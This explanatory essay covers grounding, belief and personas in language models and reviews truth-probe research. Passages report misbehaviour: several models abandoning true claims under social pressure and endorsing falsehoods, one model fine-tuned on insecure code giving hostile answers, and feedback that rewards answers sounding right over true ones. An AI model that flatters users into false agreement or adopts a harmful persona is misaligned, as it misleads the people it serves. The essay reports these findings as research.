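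Even with the right experiment, we would need to decide what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone hears about it, so people keep writing "Warsaw". A base model that also writes "Warsaw" still succeeds at predicting text, even though the statement is now false. The same answer would be a mistake for an assistant whose post-training rewarded true answers. Williams thinks a base model could still represent real places as a step toward predicting what people write, but that training on human judgements gives a further reason to expect such representations.

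## Whether training on human feedback connects words to the world

Suppose Poland has quietly moved its capital and a base model still writes "Warsaw". For the model to be wrong about Poland, one of its internal states would have to be about Poland's capital, not just about what people write. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask what could make an internal state about the capital. Training relates a network's vectors (lists of numbers) to each other and to tokens, much as Harnad's dictionary relates Chinese words to other Chinese words. It is therefore unclear how a vector could be about a city.

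Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some states inside language models are about things in the world whether or not anyone interprets the output, and that the models' words can get their meaning from these states. They do not claim that models understand, know or believe anything.

### Five kinds of grounding

Researchers use the word "grounding" for at least five different things:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about. The word "Paris" and a street map of Paris both have it, because both are about the city.
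- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to perceptions and movements. For "football", these might include the sight of a pitch, the sound of a boot hitting a ball and the movement of kicking.
- Relational grounding connects a word to other words. For example, people can learn something about "bachelor" from the sentence "Bachelors are unmarried males."
- Communicative grounding is what two speakers do to make sure they understand each other, such as asking for an ambiguous remark in other words.
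- Epistemic grounding connects words to a store of information. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, compared a patient's symptoms with a collection of rules about blood infections and suggested diagnoses.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding can solve the problem, because the other kinds connect representations to more representations. Harnad's horse detectors don't help, because we can still ask how a detector's output comes to be about horses. Coelho Mollo and Millière make an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of the inferences people draw with them. A model could learn those inferences from text. Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

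### Function and misrepresentation

On many theories of representation, a state represents what it has the function of detecting. Millière and Buckner explain why with the example of a state in a frog's brain that usually occurs when a fly goes past, and occasionally when a bee does. If states represented whatever causes them, this one would represent flies-or-bees and could never be wrong.

According to the dominant view in the philosophy of biology, the function of a trait is whatever it did in the past that explains why it still exists. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so pumping is their function. A diseased heart still has this function but performs it badly. Similarly, if frogs have a state because it helped their ancestors catch flies, its function is to detect flies. When a bee sets it off, it misrepresents the bee as a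 fly. Learning can also give states functions by keeping the ones that help an individual succeed.

A state can have such a function even if it is usually wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a predator detector may reasonably give many false alarms, since missing one predator could be fatal. Even if wind in the grass set off the detector most of the time, it would still represent predators.

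Millière and Buckner suggest a way to check whether a model's mistake comes from a misrepresentation. If a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, researchers can test whether a probe classifies the subject as plural. They can then shift the activations toward "singular". If the verb also becomes singular, this is evidence that misrepresenting the subject's number caused the mistake. But the check assumes that the probed state has the function of tracking grammatical number, and researchers have to establish that from the state's history.

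### The argument from post-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this account to language models. Their main argument runs as follows:

1. A state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing and has the function of carrying it, because selection or learning kept the state for that reason.
2. A model's states can carry information about the world, because the people who wrote its training text were responding to the world.
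3. Next-token prediction directly selects states for matching text, which does not generally give them the function of tracking anything else.
4. Post-training for factual accuracy selects states that help the model give true answers.
5. So some states of a model with such training represent things in the world, and the words they help produce are about those things.

The claim about information is the easiest to defend. Even the order of words can reflect the world, as when "Veni, vidi, vici" lists Caesar's actions in the order he performed them. The connection is indirect, but many of people's connections to the world are too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can talk about it because they have heard or read about it.

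It is harder to show that training gives a state the right function. Millière and Buckner cite Butlin (2021), who doubts that next-token prediction can do this. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that predicting tokens can be how a system serves its ultimate function, such as describing things accurately.

They illustrate this with direct preference optimization, a form of post-training that does not need a second network to predict people's rankings. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and choose the more truthful one. Training then makes the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. Suppose one state carries information about which city is the capital of Australia. The state helps the model produce the answers judges choose, so training keeps it, and it acquires the function of tracking the capital.

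They also argue, more tentatively, that training on prediction alone is sometimes enough. Othello-GPT learned to track the discs because this helped it predict legal moves, so its states may have the function of representing the board. This argument is less convincing for ordinary text, where a model can often predict the next word without tracking the facts.

It is also unclear which of a model's states get functions from post-training. Judges compare answers to a limited number of questions, and perhaps none of these mention Peano. A model's state for Peano might then come entirely from next-token prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière could say that post-training selects a general way of using stored information, including information about Peano. Researchers could test this by comparing how a model uses the same states before and after post-training.

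### Raters who reward what sounds right

The simplified example assumes that raters can recognize the truth. Suppose most raters think Sydney is the capital of Australia and nobody looks it up. Training will then favour "Sydney" and keep the states that match what raters believe. Ratings also reward helpfulness and harmlessness, so a pleasant answer may be rated above a more accurate one.

A false answer that convinces a rater earns the same reward as a true one, whereas a frog that swallows a pebble gets no food from it, however much the pebble looked like a fly. The training responds directly to approval, and truth affects it only by affecting what raters approve of.

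However, the truth often affects what raters approve of. If raters consult a reliable atlas, they will prefer "Canberra" because it is Australia's capital, and this helps explain why training kept the states that produce that answer. So whether a state acquires the function of tracking the world may depend on how the raters judged answers. If they checked answers about geography but not medicine, the same model could have states that track geographical facts and states that track what sounds convincing about medicine.

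Philosophers have a similar dispute about whether the frog's state represents flies, food or small dark moving things. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that if we treat theories of content as scientific explanations, it is misguided to worry about exactly what a state represents. But for language models, the difference matters to the explanation, because a state that tracks the truth and one that tracks raters' opinions lead to different answers wherever the raters are wrong. Researchers could train one model with raters who check every answer and another with raters who go by their impressions, then ask both models about common misconceptions.

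Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, predicts that feedback based on people's preferences will make answers fit a conversation better before it makes them more responsive to the facts. Reynolds also cites Ruyant (2026), who concludes more sceptically that language models represent what is appropriate to say or write, not the world. If raters mostly reward what sounds right, training on their feedback gives little reason to reject Ruyant's conclusion.

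Automatic checks are better evidence for grounding than human feedback. When a program runs a model's code and rewards the model for passing tests, the reward depends on what the code does rather than on anyone's impression of it. But the tests may miss errors, and they cover only what a program can check.

### Images and robot bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can connect its words to things without a camera or a body, since text can supply the information and post-training can supply the function. They also argue that adding a camera or a body is not enough. A model that receives images might only have learned to represent patterns of pixels, and connecting a language model to a robot so that it can translate "pick up the cup" into motor commands does not make its existing states represent cups.

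Labelled photographs would let the octopus pick out a coconut from a row of fruit. But as with elms and beeches, being able to recognize something is different from being able to refer to it.

In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss robots whose training includes perception and action. Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series learn from images, language, and the robot's bodily states and movements. Training keeps some of their internal states because those states help the robot choose successful actions. A state that helps a robot grasp cups plausibly represents cups, because whether a grasp succeeds doesn't depend on whether it looks right to a human observer.

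Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the post, objected that engineers also tune simple automatic controllers so that the controllers' internal states guide successful behaviour. A car's cruise control, for example, responds to the difference between the car's speed and a set speed. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the cruise control has a state about the car's speed, since they don't claim that representing something requires understanding it. If they do accept this, referential grounding is a fairly low standard.

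*Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what a connection between words and the world achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. One answer is that it would allow a model's states to be right or wrong about the world regardless of how people interpret them. On representationalist accounts, this is necessary for belief but far from sufficient.

### Text that people have already grounded

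Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models circumvent the grounding problem instead of solving it. They compare two ways for a person to answer a question. She can consult and interpret what people have written, or she can ask a model and interpret its output. Let h be her situation, including what she knows and what she wants to find out. P_human(h) is the set of claims that an idealized person could draw from reliable content in that situation. P_AI(h) is the set of claims that a person would take from the model's output. The model's answer is sound if

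P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

This means that the idealized person could have drawn every claim in the model's answer from reliable content. Any other claim is a hallucination, even if it is true, but a false claim is not a hallucination if reliable content supports it.

People can also learn about the world through experience. Someone who doesn't know what colour snow is can go and look. Floridi and colleagues include this possibility in their description of people but not of language models. In their view, a model can say correct things about snow only because it draws on content that people have already connected to the world.

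Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a model's connection to snow depends on people. But they distinguish how a state came to be about something from whether it is about that thing. Izzy, who has only ever seen text on a screen, also depends on other people's experience of snow, but he can presumably refer to snow. So the model's states may still be grounded even though people did the original grounding.

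Floridi and colleagues describe training as a sequence that turns human-written content into tokens, then datasets, then a trained model. Their description has no separate step in which people check the model's answers against the world. If raters look at snow before judging an answer about its colour during post-training, their observations can affect the model even if nobody had written them down before. The model's access to the world is still indirect, but it involves more than reusing text that people have already grounded.

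### Partial profiles and the ability to correct mistakes

Rhee criticizes the view that reference is a single link between a word and an object. When people refer to Paris, they rely on a "referential profile", which includes descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings and ways of accepting correction. A language model has only some of these. It can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas and reason about either, but it has no memories of walking through a city. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative form of reference that differs from ours.

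Rhee also thinks Coelho Mollo and Millière separate referential grounding too sharply from relational grounding. A text-trained model has access to people's dealings with Paris only through relations among words, so relational grounding would be how the model gets referential grounding, even though relational grounding is not enough by itself.

Profiles help describe how well someone can use a name, but it is less clear that they determine what the name refers to. Luke knew only one sentence about Peano, and it was false, yet his message was about Peano just as much as a biography would be. Rhee accepts that a history of use can connect a name to its bearer, and uses profiles to explain how that connection guides what a model writes. So a model could fully refer to Paris while having only part of a person's ability to talk about it.

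Reynolds asks whether a system that represents the world can also discover and correct its mistakes. The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" means the same thing whether it comes from a laboratory with a calibrated instrument or from a model that writes it because such numbers are common in reports. But the laboratory can repeat the measurement or recalibrate the instrument, while the model on its own has no access to the sample.

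Reynolds calls an output "answerable" to the extent that a mismatch with the facts can affect what a system produces, accepts or withdraws. A model trained on text can have derivative answerability, because its training text reflects mistakes that people found and corrected. Live answerability requires a way for new facts to affect the current output, such as a sensor or a search of recent records. A system has corrective control only if it can use live information to detect and fix a new mistake. A model that runs its code, reads an error message and fixes the code has some corrective control over that task.

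This implies that different additions to a model should improve different abilities. Letting a model search records should help most when it otherwise lacks access to them, and images should help with some perceptual tasks before they help with calibrated measurement. Reynolds says it would count against the proposed distinctions if such additions helped indiscriminately.

Corrective control is distinct from reference. If Poland moved its capital after a model's training ended, the model could have a state about the capital that was now wrong and no way to detect the error. A castaway on a desert island would be in the same position, but she could still have a false belief about Poland's capital.

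## Whether a chatbot believes its answers, and what the believer would be

Suppose Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it's Burundi. She then asks BOT, an imaginary chatbot that runs on a language model, and gets the same answer. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, doesn't object if Alice casually says that Bob and BOT both knew the answer, just as people say that a phone thinks it is in the car park. But he denies that BOT believes its answer in the sense in which Bob believes his.

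### The bare model and the whole system

Bob knows that Alice asked the question, and he answers because he wants to tell her something. If she doubts him, he can look at a map or ask someone else. The language model inside BOT receives a text that resembles a script. The text starts with a line about a user talking to a knowledgeable AI agent, followed by a few sample questions with answers, Alice's question, and BOT's name with a colon. The model then computes which words are likely to come next.

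Shanahan argues that knowing which word is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. This is right, but a system could have both kinds of knowledge. Bob could complete the sentence because he knows where Burundi is. Shanahan also claims that the mechanisms inside a bare model cannot be sensitive to whether its word sequences are true. Othello-GPT makes this hard to accept as a general claim, because its predictions depend on an internal record of where the discs are.

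Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, notes that people have more than once read his earlier paper as reductionist, and says he generally prefers to ask how we should use words. His better argument is about when the word "belief" is appropriate. He thinks a system can have beliefs about the world only if it can update them appropriately in light of evidence from the world. An encyclopedia contains the fact about Burundi but can't update it in this way, and neither can a bare model.

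A larger system built around a language model might come closer to having beliefs, and Shanahan considers three additions. If BOT regularly consulted Wikipedia and used it to correct its model, the case for saying it has beliefs would be stronger. Images help less than one might expect, because a model that labels a photograph "dog" may be responding to a kennel in the picture rather than to the dog. A robot can act on its surroundings, but the one he discusses, SayCan, used language only to take instructions and to choose among simple actions, such as finding a sponge. Shanahan recommends caution in all three cases, because none of these systems learned language by living among other speakers in a shared world.

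Many agents in 2026 meet part of his condition. An agent that finds a current map and corrects its answer has some of what Reynolds calls corrective control. But such corrections usually last only as long as the task, because the model's weights don't change. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists persistent learning among the things current models lack, along with a body and a stable internal state. Some agents save notes and read them later, as a person with severe amnesia might. If an agent reliably consulted its notes and acted on them, it would be fairly natural to say it had updated its beliefs. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that there is still little evidence on how memory, tools, images and action affect the cognitive status of language models.

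Agents do much less to meet the demand that a believer live among other speakers, but it isn't clear that belief requires this. Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with a screen, presumably has beliefs about what he reads. One could reply that Izzy has a human brain, but that would make his beliefs depend on his brain rather than on a shared world.

### From one answer to a whole mind

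Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, begin with the same kind of exchange and reach the opposite conclusion. They think theories of mind and facts about how a network computes are the wrong place to start. We should start with what anyone can observe, for example that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it. Applied to Burundi, their argument runs as follows:

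1. The chatbot understands Alice's question and answers it correctly, as it does with many other questions.
2. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
3. Anything that reliably answers a variety of questions on a topic knows things about that topic.
4. Anything that knows something also believes it.
5. Answering a question is a speech act, and so an action.
6. Anything that acts has intentions, and so has goals.
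7. Anything that can choose actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason.

Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They think each of steps 2 to 7 is a reasonable inference that we should accept unless we have strong evidence against it, though they don't insist that the steps hold by definition.

The first step is the weakest, because "answers" can mean two things. A railway's automated phone line gives correct departure times for hundreds of trains. If that counts as answering, step 3 fails, since nobody thinks the phone line knows anything about trains. If answering requires understanding the question and intending to inform the person asking, the later steps are plausible, but the first step assumes that a chatbot does both, which Shanahan denies.

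Cappelen and Dever can point out that a chatbot also plans weekends in Paris, edits essays and gives arguments for its claims. They add that we discover other people's beliefs by talking to them, without examining their neurons. But we have a serious alternative explanation of why the chatbot sounds like someone who knows some geography, and we have none for Bob. The chatbot's developers trained it to continue text written by people who know geography. This explanation might be wrong, or might describe the same facts as an explanation in terms of beliefs, only at a lower level, but simple observation can't rule it out.

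### Goals and responsibility

If a chatbot believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda, we would expect the belief to affect more than its answers to quiz questions. If a user asks it to plan a lorry's route from Kigali in Rwanda to Bujumbura in Burundi, it should send the lorry south. If a small change in the wording of the request made it send the lorry north through Uganda, we could hardly explain its output as an attempt to get the lorry to Bujumbura.

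In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein treat dispositions to act as a separate requirement from internal representations. They conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether the models have robust dispositions to act. Some of the evidence for such dispositions comes from game-theoretic settings, where the best choice depends on what other players do. The two philosophers find this evidence suggestive but inconclusive.

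A later proposal by Goldstein and Lederman, which Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe in *Where is the Mind?*, is more definite about what chatbots want. On this view, they want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to achieve whatever goals the prompt gives them. The desire to be honest, together with a belief about Burundi, predicts the answer Alice got. If a teacher asks for three wrong options for a multiple-choice question, the same belief and the desire to achieve the teacher's goal predict that the chatbot will leave Burundi out.

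One objection is that these goals are not the chatbot's own, because its developers and users chose them. But a clerk at an information desk also answers questions because her employer wants her to, and she still believes what she says. A more important difference is that the clerk has other goals and could refuse or resign. This may count against Cappelen and Dever's claim that a chatbot is an agent on a par with humans. It is a weaker reason to deny that the chatbot has beliefs, since what a system takes to be true doesn't depend on whose goals it serves.

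Another objection is that nobody can hold a chatbot responsible for what it says. If Bob is wrong, Alice can blame him, and he may be embarrassed and check more carefully next time. Some philosophers think that asserting something means taking on this kind of responsibility. If they are right and a chatbot can't take it on, then it hasn't asserted anything and step 5 of Cappelen and Dever's argument fails. The chatbot could still have beliefs without making assertions, as a dog does.

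A less demanding concept may help in such cases. In 2023, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposed "belief*", which a system can have without much of what accompanies human belief, as long as its answers are consistent. Moore and colleagues found that language models gave fairly consistent answers about simple topics when researchers reworded, translated or reformatted the questions, but were less consistent on controversial ones. So a model might believe* that Burundi is south of Rwanda but have no belief* about whether euthanasia is wrong.

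### Holding a claim under pressure

A chatbot with steady answers should also keep to them through some disagreement. Cappelen and Dever mention that if ChatGPT attributes *The Varieties of Reference* to John McDowell and a user says that Gareth Evans wrote it, ChatGPT admits the mistake. We would expect this from something that learns from what people tell it. But if ChatGPT accepted false corrections just as readily, it would only be agreeing with the user.

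In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested how well models hold on to very basic claims. They define a core belief as one that many other beliefs and inferences depend on. People tend to protect such beliefs even when they can't answer an argument against them. For example, someone who loses a debate with a clever flat-earther will normally conclude that there was a trick in the argument.

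Sokol and colleagues chose five claims: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models that were available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026. In each conversation the tester asserted the opposite of one claim, let the model reject it, and then applied pressure of four kinds:

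- Arguments that the model only repeats its training data and so knows nothing.
- Appeals to friendship or trust.
- Demands that the model apply its earlier concessions consistently.
- Remarks about the model's debating habits, such as conceding a point and then finding a graceful way to stop.

None of this was evidence about the shape of the Earth or the capital of Spain. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving in if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgment.

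They found conversations in which each of the sixteen models gave in. All eight older models gave in to appeals to friendship and trust alone. When a tester asked DeepSeek Reasoner to stop hiding behind its training data, it replied that there was nothing left to hide behind and that the Earth was flat. Some of the newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted such appeals even when the user threatened to end the conversation. They gave in later, typically after conceding that their confidence only reflected their training data and then accepting that this applied to the disputed claim.

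This is good evidence that the models' commitment to these claims has limits, but it doesn't show how often they give in. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as failing if it failed once. They also grouped suspending judgment with endorsing the falsehood, although a careful person might suspend judgment after a long argument about scepticism. The paper is inconsistent about whether conversations stopped when a model gave in or always ran for twenty turns, so it is hard to compare how long different models held out.

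Sokol and colleagues did not test people in the same conversations, but they expect that people would more often say something like "I can't answer your argument, but the Earth is still round", which none of the models said when they gave in. That seems plausible. But people also say things they don't believe to end an argument or please a friend, and the testers asked the models for a statement without caveats. The scoring excluded answers that a model presented as hypothetical, but it couldn't exclude pretence that the model didn't mention.

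After GPT-4o gave in, it described a flat world in which ships fade into the haze and the sun moves overhead like a lamp. Sokol and colleagues point out that this fits either a change of belief or reasoning from a supposition. One could test which by asking the model, later in the same conversation, to plan a flight from Sydney to Santiago. If it routed the plane over the South Pacific as usual, the earlier statement was probably a performance. Sokol and colleagues suggest checking whether the network's internal representation of the claim changes when the model gives in.

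The experiment also measures how firmly models hold claims more than whether they believe anything. People easily give up many of their beliefs, such as that a friend still lives in Germany. Cappelen and Dever warn against inferring from poor performance that a system has no mind, since children also make things up and refuse to defend what they say. But someone who adopts Schwitzgebel's standard can't dismiss the result on these grounds, because that standard requires steady answers. The natural conclusion is that models have belief* to a degree, and that newer models have more of it.

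### One model, two characters

So far, "the chatbot" has meant whatever gives the answer, but that could be several things. Suppose a user asks for a radio sketch in which Grace, a geography teacher, argues with Felix, a boastful traveller. Grace says that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Felix insists that the country south of Rwanda is Uganda, which is in fact to the north. The same model writes both lines, so if producing a sentence sincerely were enough to believe it, we would first have to know which lines are sincere to tell what the model believes.

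In 2023, Shanahan and two colleagues proposed understanding chatbots as playing roles, building on an earlier description of language models as "simulators". On this account, a model can play a huge range of characters and plays one that suits the context. Grace, Felix and the helpful assistant that answered Alice are all such characters.

When people play roles, we can usually separate the player from the character. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen who can't stand bards. Roberta wants to enjoy the game and keep it going, and she has beliefs about how the Queen would behave. If a language model were like Roberta, we could ask what it believes when it isn't playing anyone. But according to Beckmann and Butlin, the simulator view can be read as saying that nobody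 is in Roberta's position. On this reading, the model is too unlike an individual agent to count, and the characters are too numerous and short-lived. The assistant's answer to Alice would then have much the same status as Grace's line in the sketch.

### Weights, instances and threads

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that the believer behind the characters is not the model itself, meaning its architecture and weights, though that is the most obvious candidate. He attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to the systems we talk to, which leaves open whether they have genuine mental states. As Beckmann and Butlin report, he rejects the model as the owner of these states because it is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts. For example, a developer could use the same weights for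 two conversations, with the model always speaking as Grace in one and as Felix in the other.

A particular machine is no better as a candidate for the believer. A machine in New York may process a user's first message, one in Texas the second and one in California the third, and each also works on other people's conversations. Chalmers therefore looks for something that lasts through a conversation and has reasonably coherent quasi-beliefs. One option is a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation, on whatever hardware. Grace and Felix would be talking to two different virtual instances, so there would be two quasi-believers who disagree with each other, and neither would contradict itself.

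Chalmers prefers a slightly different option, in which the thing we talk to is a thread. A thread is a series of virtual instances, each taking over the conversation from the last. Companies sometimes switch models during a conversation, for example when a hard question needs a slower model. On this view, Alice would be talking to the same thing before and after the switch.

Jonathan Birch thinks the impression of a lasting conversation partner is an illusion, because almost all that connects one step of processing to the next is the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more carries over. The network stores intermediate results for each token, and attention uses them in processing every later token. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model by current standards, the prediction after 100 earlier tokens uses 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections to these stored results, each carrying 128 numbers.

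These stored results can include plans, such as the rhyme word "rabbit" in the earlier experiment with Claude. Beckmann and Butlin imagine that the company switches models after the words "His hunger". The new model can't use the old model's stored results, so it has to process the transcript again, and it might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a switch probably replaces one mind with another, which favours virtual instances over threads. If the same model continues on another machine, reprocessing the transcript recreates nearly the same states, so the instance can survive the move.

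The argument is more convincing for plans than for the belief about Burundi. Two good models will both represent Burundi as south of Rwanda, though they encode this differently. Someone who cares about the content of beliefs could say that this belief survives the switch even if the plan doesn't.

### Personas as believers

A virtual instance can change character during a conversation. Chalmers reports that people write to him claiming that a conscious being has emerged in their chats. He calls this character "Aura". Christina Lu and colleagues reproduced a similar shift by repeatedly asking a model about its own experience. As the model began to talk like Aura, its activations moved away from the pattern for the helpful assistant. When the researchers kept the activations near that pattern, the Aura-like behaviour disappeared.

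Beckmann and Butlin distinguish such personas, which are stable profiles of traits, values and beliefs, from the many shallower roles a model can play. Some of the evidence for personas comes from training with surprisingly broad effects. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. When they asked it about other subjects, it gave hostile or dangerous answers to half of their test questions, while versions trained on secure code gave none. It seems more likely that the training activated an "evil" persona the model could already produce than that examples of bad code taught it a whole set of malicious opinions.

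The difference between roles and personas matters for Felix. An assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model that researchers have pushed more deeply into the character does not. Sturgeon, Africa and Black found in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) that convincing historical roles left a model's internal representations of what is true largely intact, whereas training that brought out the evil persona changed them more broadly. If Felix is only a role, the network probably still represents Burundi as the right answer while it writes his line. In that case, neither Grace nor Felix is a separate believer, and any belief belongs to whatever is playing them.

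A complete change of persona may be different. According to Beckmann and Butlin, *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen and colleagues, 2026) found that an internal direction for "true" and "false" depended on the active persona. If so, the network may have no persona-independent record of what the model believes while a persona says something else.

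Beckmann and Butlin therefore add two candidates. On the instance-persona view, a believer is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, so when the assistant turns into Aura, one believer replaces another. On the model-persona view, a believer consists of the mechanisms in a running model that produce a given persona, wherever that persona appears. On this view, a user who lost her account and got the same model to produce Aura again would be talking to the same Aura.

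The table shows how many believers there would be in three situations, assuming that there are any.

| Candidate | Two users talk to the same assistant | The company switches models mid-conversation | The assistant turns into Aura |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | One | Two | One |
| Virtual instance | Two | Two | One |
| Thread | Two | One | One |
| Instance-persona | Two | Two | Two |
| Model-persona | One | Two | Two |

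Aura's memory of what the assistant discussed is a problem for the instance-persona view. We don't usually say that a person dies when an injury changes her personality, partly because she keeps her memories. Beckmann and Butlin also found a gap in the persona's activity while the model processes the user's messages. In Qwen 3 32B, the activations for those messages hardly depended on whether the assistant or Aura was giving the replies. The persona seems to return because the model uses stored results from its own earlier replies. When Beckmann and Butlin edited those results toward the assistant and asked the model ten times who it was, it called itself a language model every time. Without the edit, it called itself a ghost in the machine. This was a small experiment on one model, but it suggests that if the persona is the believer, it would have to last through periods when it isn't active.

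On the model-persona view, a single believer can accept contradictory things at the same time. One user might credibly tell Aura that Rwanda and Burundi have agreed to merge, while another tells it that the talks have failed. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times. The comparison isn't very close, because a person who changes her mind can notice the change, whereas nothing from one conversation is available in the other. Counting two believers would be simpler for an interpretationist, since that predicts what each user will hear next.

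The choice of candidate matters most for beliefs like these, which a system forms during a conversation. It matters less for a belief about where Burundi is, because a model learns that in training and every instance starts with the same weights, though it takes experiments to find out whether they all act on it in the same way.

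## Looking for beliefs inside the network with truth probes

A language model that writes Felix's line about Uganda produces the same sentence as one that has the geography wrong, but their activations might differ. Representationalists would look in those activations for the belief that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Researchers have looked for beliefs this way using truth probes, which classify sentences as true or false using only a model's activations.

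### Training a probe on labelled sentences

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained probes on 6,084 sentences labeled true or false. The sentences covered animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. They included truths such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and falsehoods such as "Alan Turing invented the power loom".

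Azaria and Mitchell ran each sentence through a language model and recorded the activations at the end of the sentence. They then trained a small neural network, the probe, to turn these activations into a number between 0 and 1, closer to 1 for true sentences and closer to 0 for false ones. To check that the probe had not just learned about particular topics, they trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they used two models of about seven billion weights each, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, and tested five layers from the middle of the network to the end.

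The title of Azaria and Mitchell's paper claims more than this experiment can show, because a probe that separates true sentences from false ones may have learned to detect something other than truth.

### Searching without labels

A probe of this kind also needs people who know the right answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that doesn't, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. Researchers run both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" through a model. A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for the statement and p⁻ for its negation. Training adjusts the probe to make the sum of two terms as small as possible, averaged over many such pairs:

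consistency term = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence term = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

Suppose the probe starts with p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.3. These add up to more than 1, so the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. The confidence term is 0.3² = 0.09, and the total is 0.13. The table compares this with other outputs the probe could give for the same pair.

| p⁺ (Paris is the capital) | p⁻ (Paris is not the capital) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
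|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

With only the consistency term, the probe could output 0.5 for everything, and with only the confidence term, it could output 0 for everything. The sum penalizes both. But the last two rows have the same total, although one has Paris as the capital and the other does not. The method sorts statements into two groups but does not identify which group contains the true ones. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy, so a probe could not score below 50%.

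A probe could also reach a low total just by detecting the word "not". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues averaged the activations for all the positive versions and subtracted that average from each positive version's activations. They did the same for the negated versions. This should remove the effect of the wording and leave the difference between true and false.

They tested CCS on six models and ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had trained on most of the test questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after correcting for their bias toward certain answers. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

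One test by Burns and colleagues bears on the difference between believing and saying. They put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, which should lead a model to continue with more wrong answers. This had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model's activations did not fall (82.1% without the wrong answers, 83.8% with them). So UnifiedQA's activations still carried information about the right answers when its output was wrong.

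### Testing the probes on negated sentences

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt both methods for LLaMA 30b, a larger model from Meta. Probes trained on labelled sentences did fairly well at first. On topics left out of their training, they classified between 69% and 97% of sentences correctly, depending on the topic and the layer.

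Azaria and Mitchell's sentences included hardly any negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann added some, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes that had classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts correctly were right about only 37% to 41% of the negated ones, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" altogether would have scored about 18%, so these probes seem to have partly ignored it.

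Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on the positive versions of the scientific facts and on 550 negated sentences about companies. This raised accuracy on the negated facts only a little, to between 53% and 60%. The probes could not reliably apply negation from the company sentences to the scientific facts.

CCS did no better. Its probes reached very low totals, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for positive sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, although only about half of each group was true. The probe had mostly learned to detect negation, which subtracting the averages should have prevented. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points to a related weakness. Even if the subtraction removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a sentence, the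 next most prominent need not be truth.

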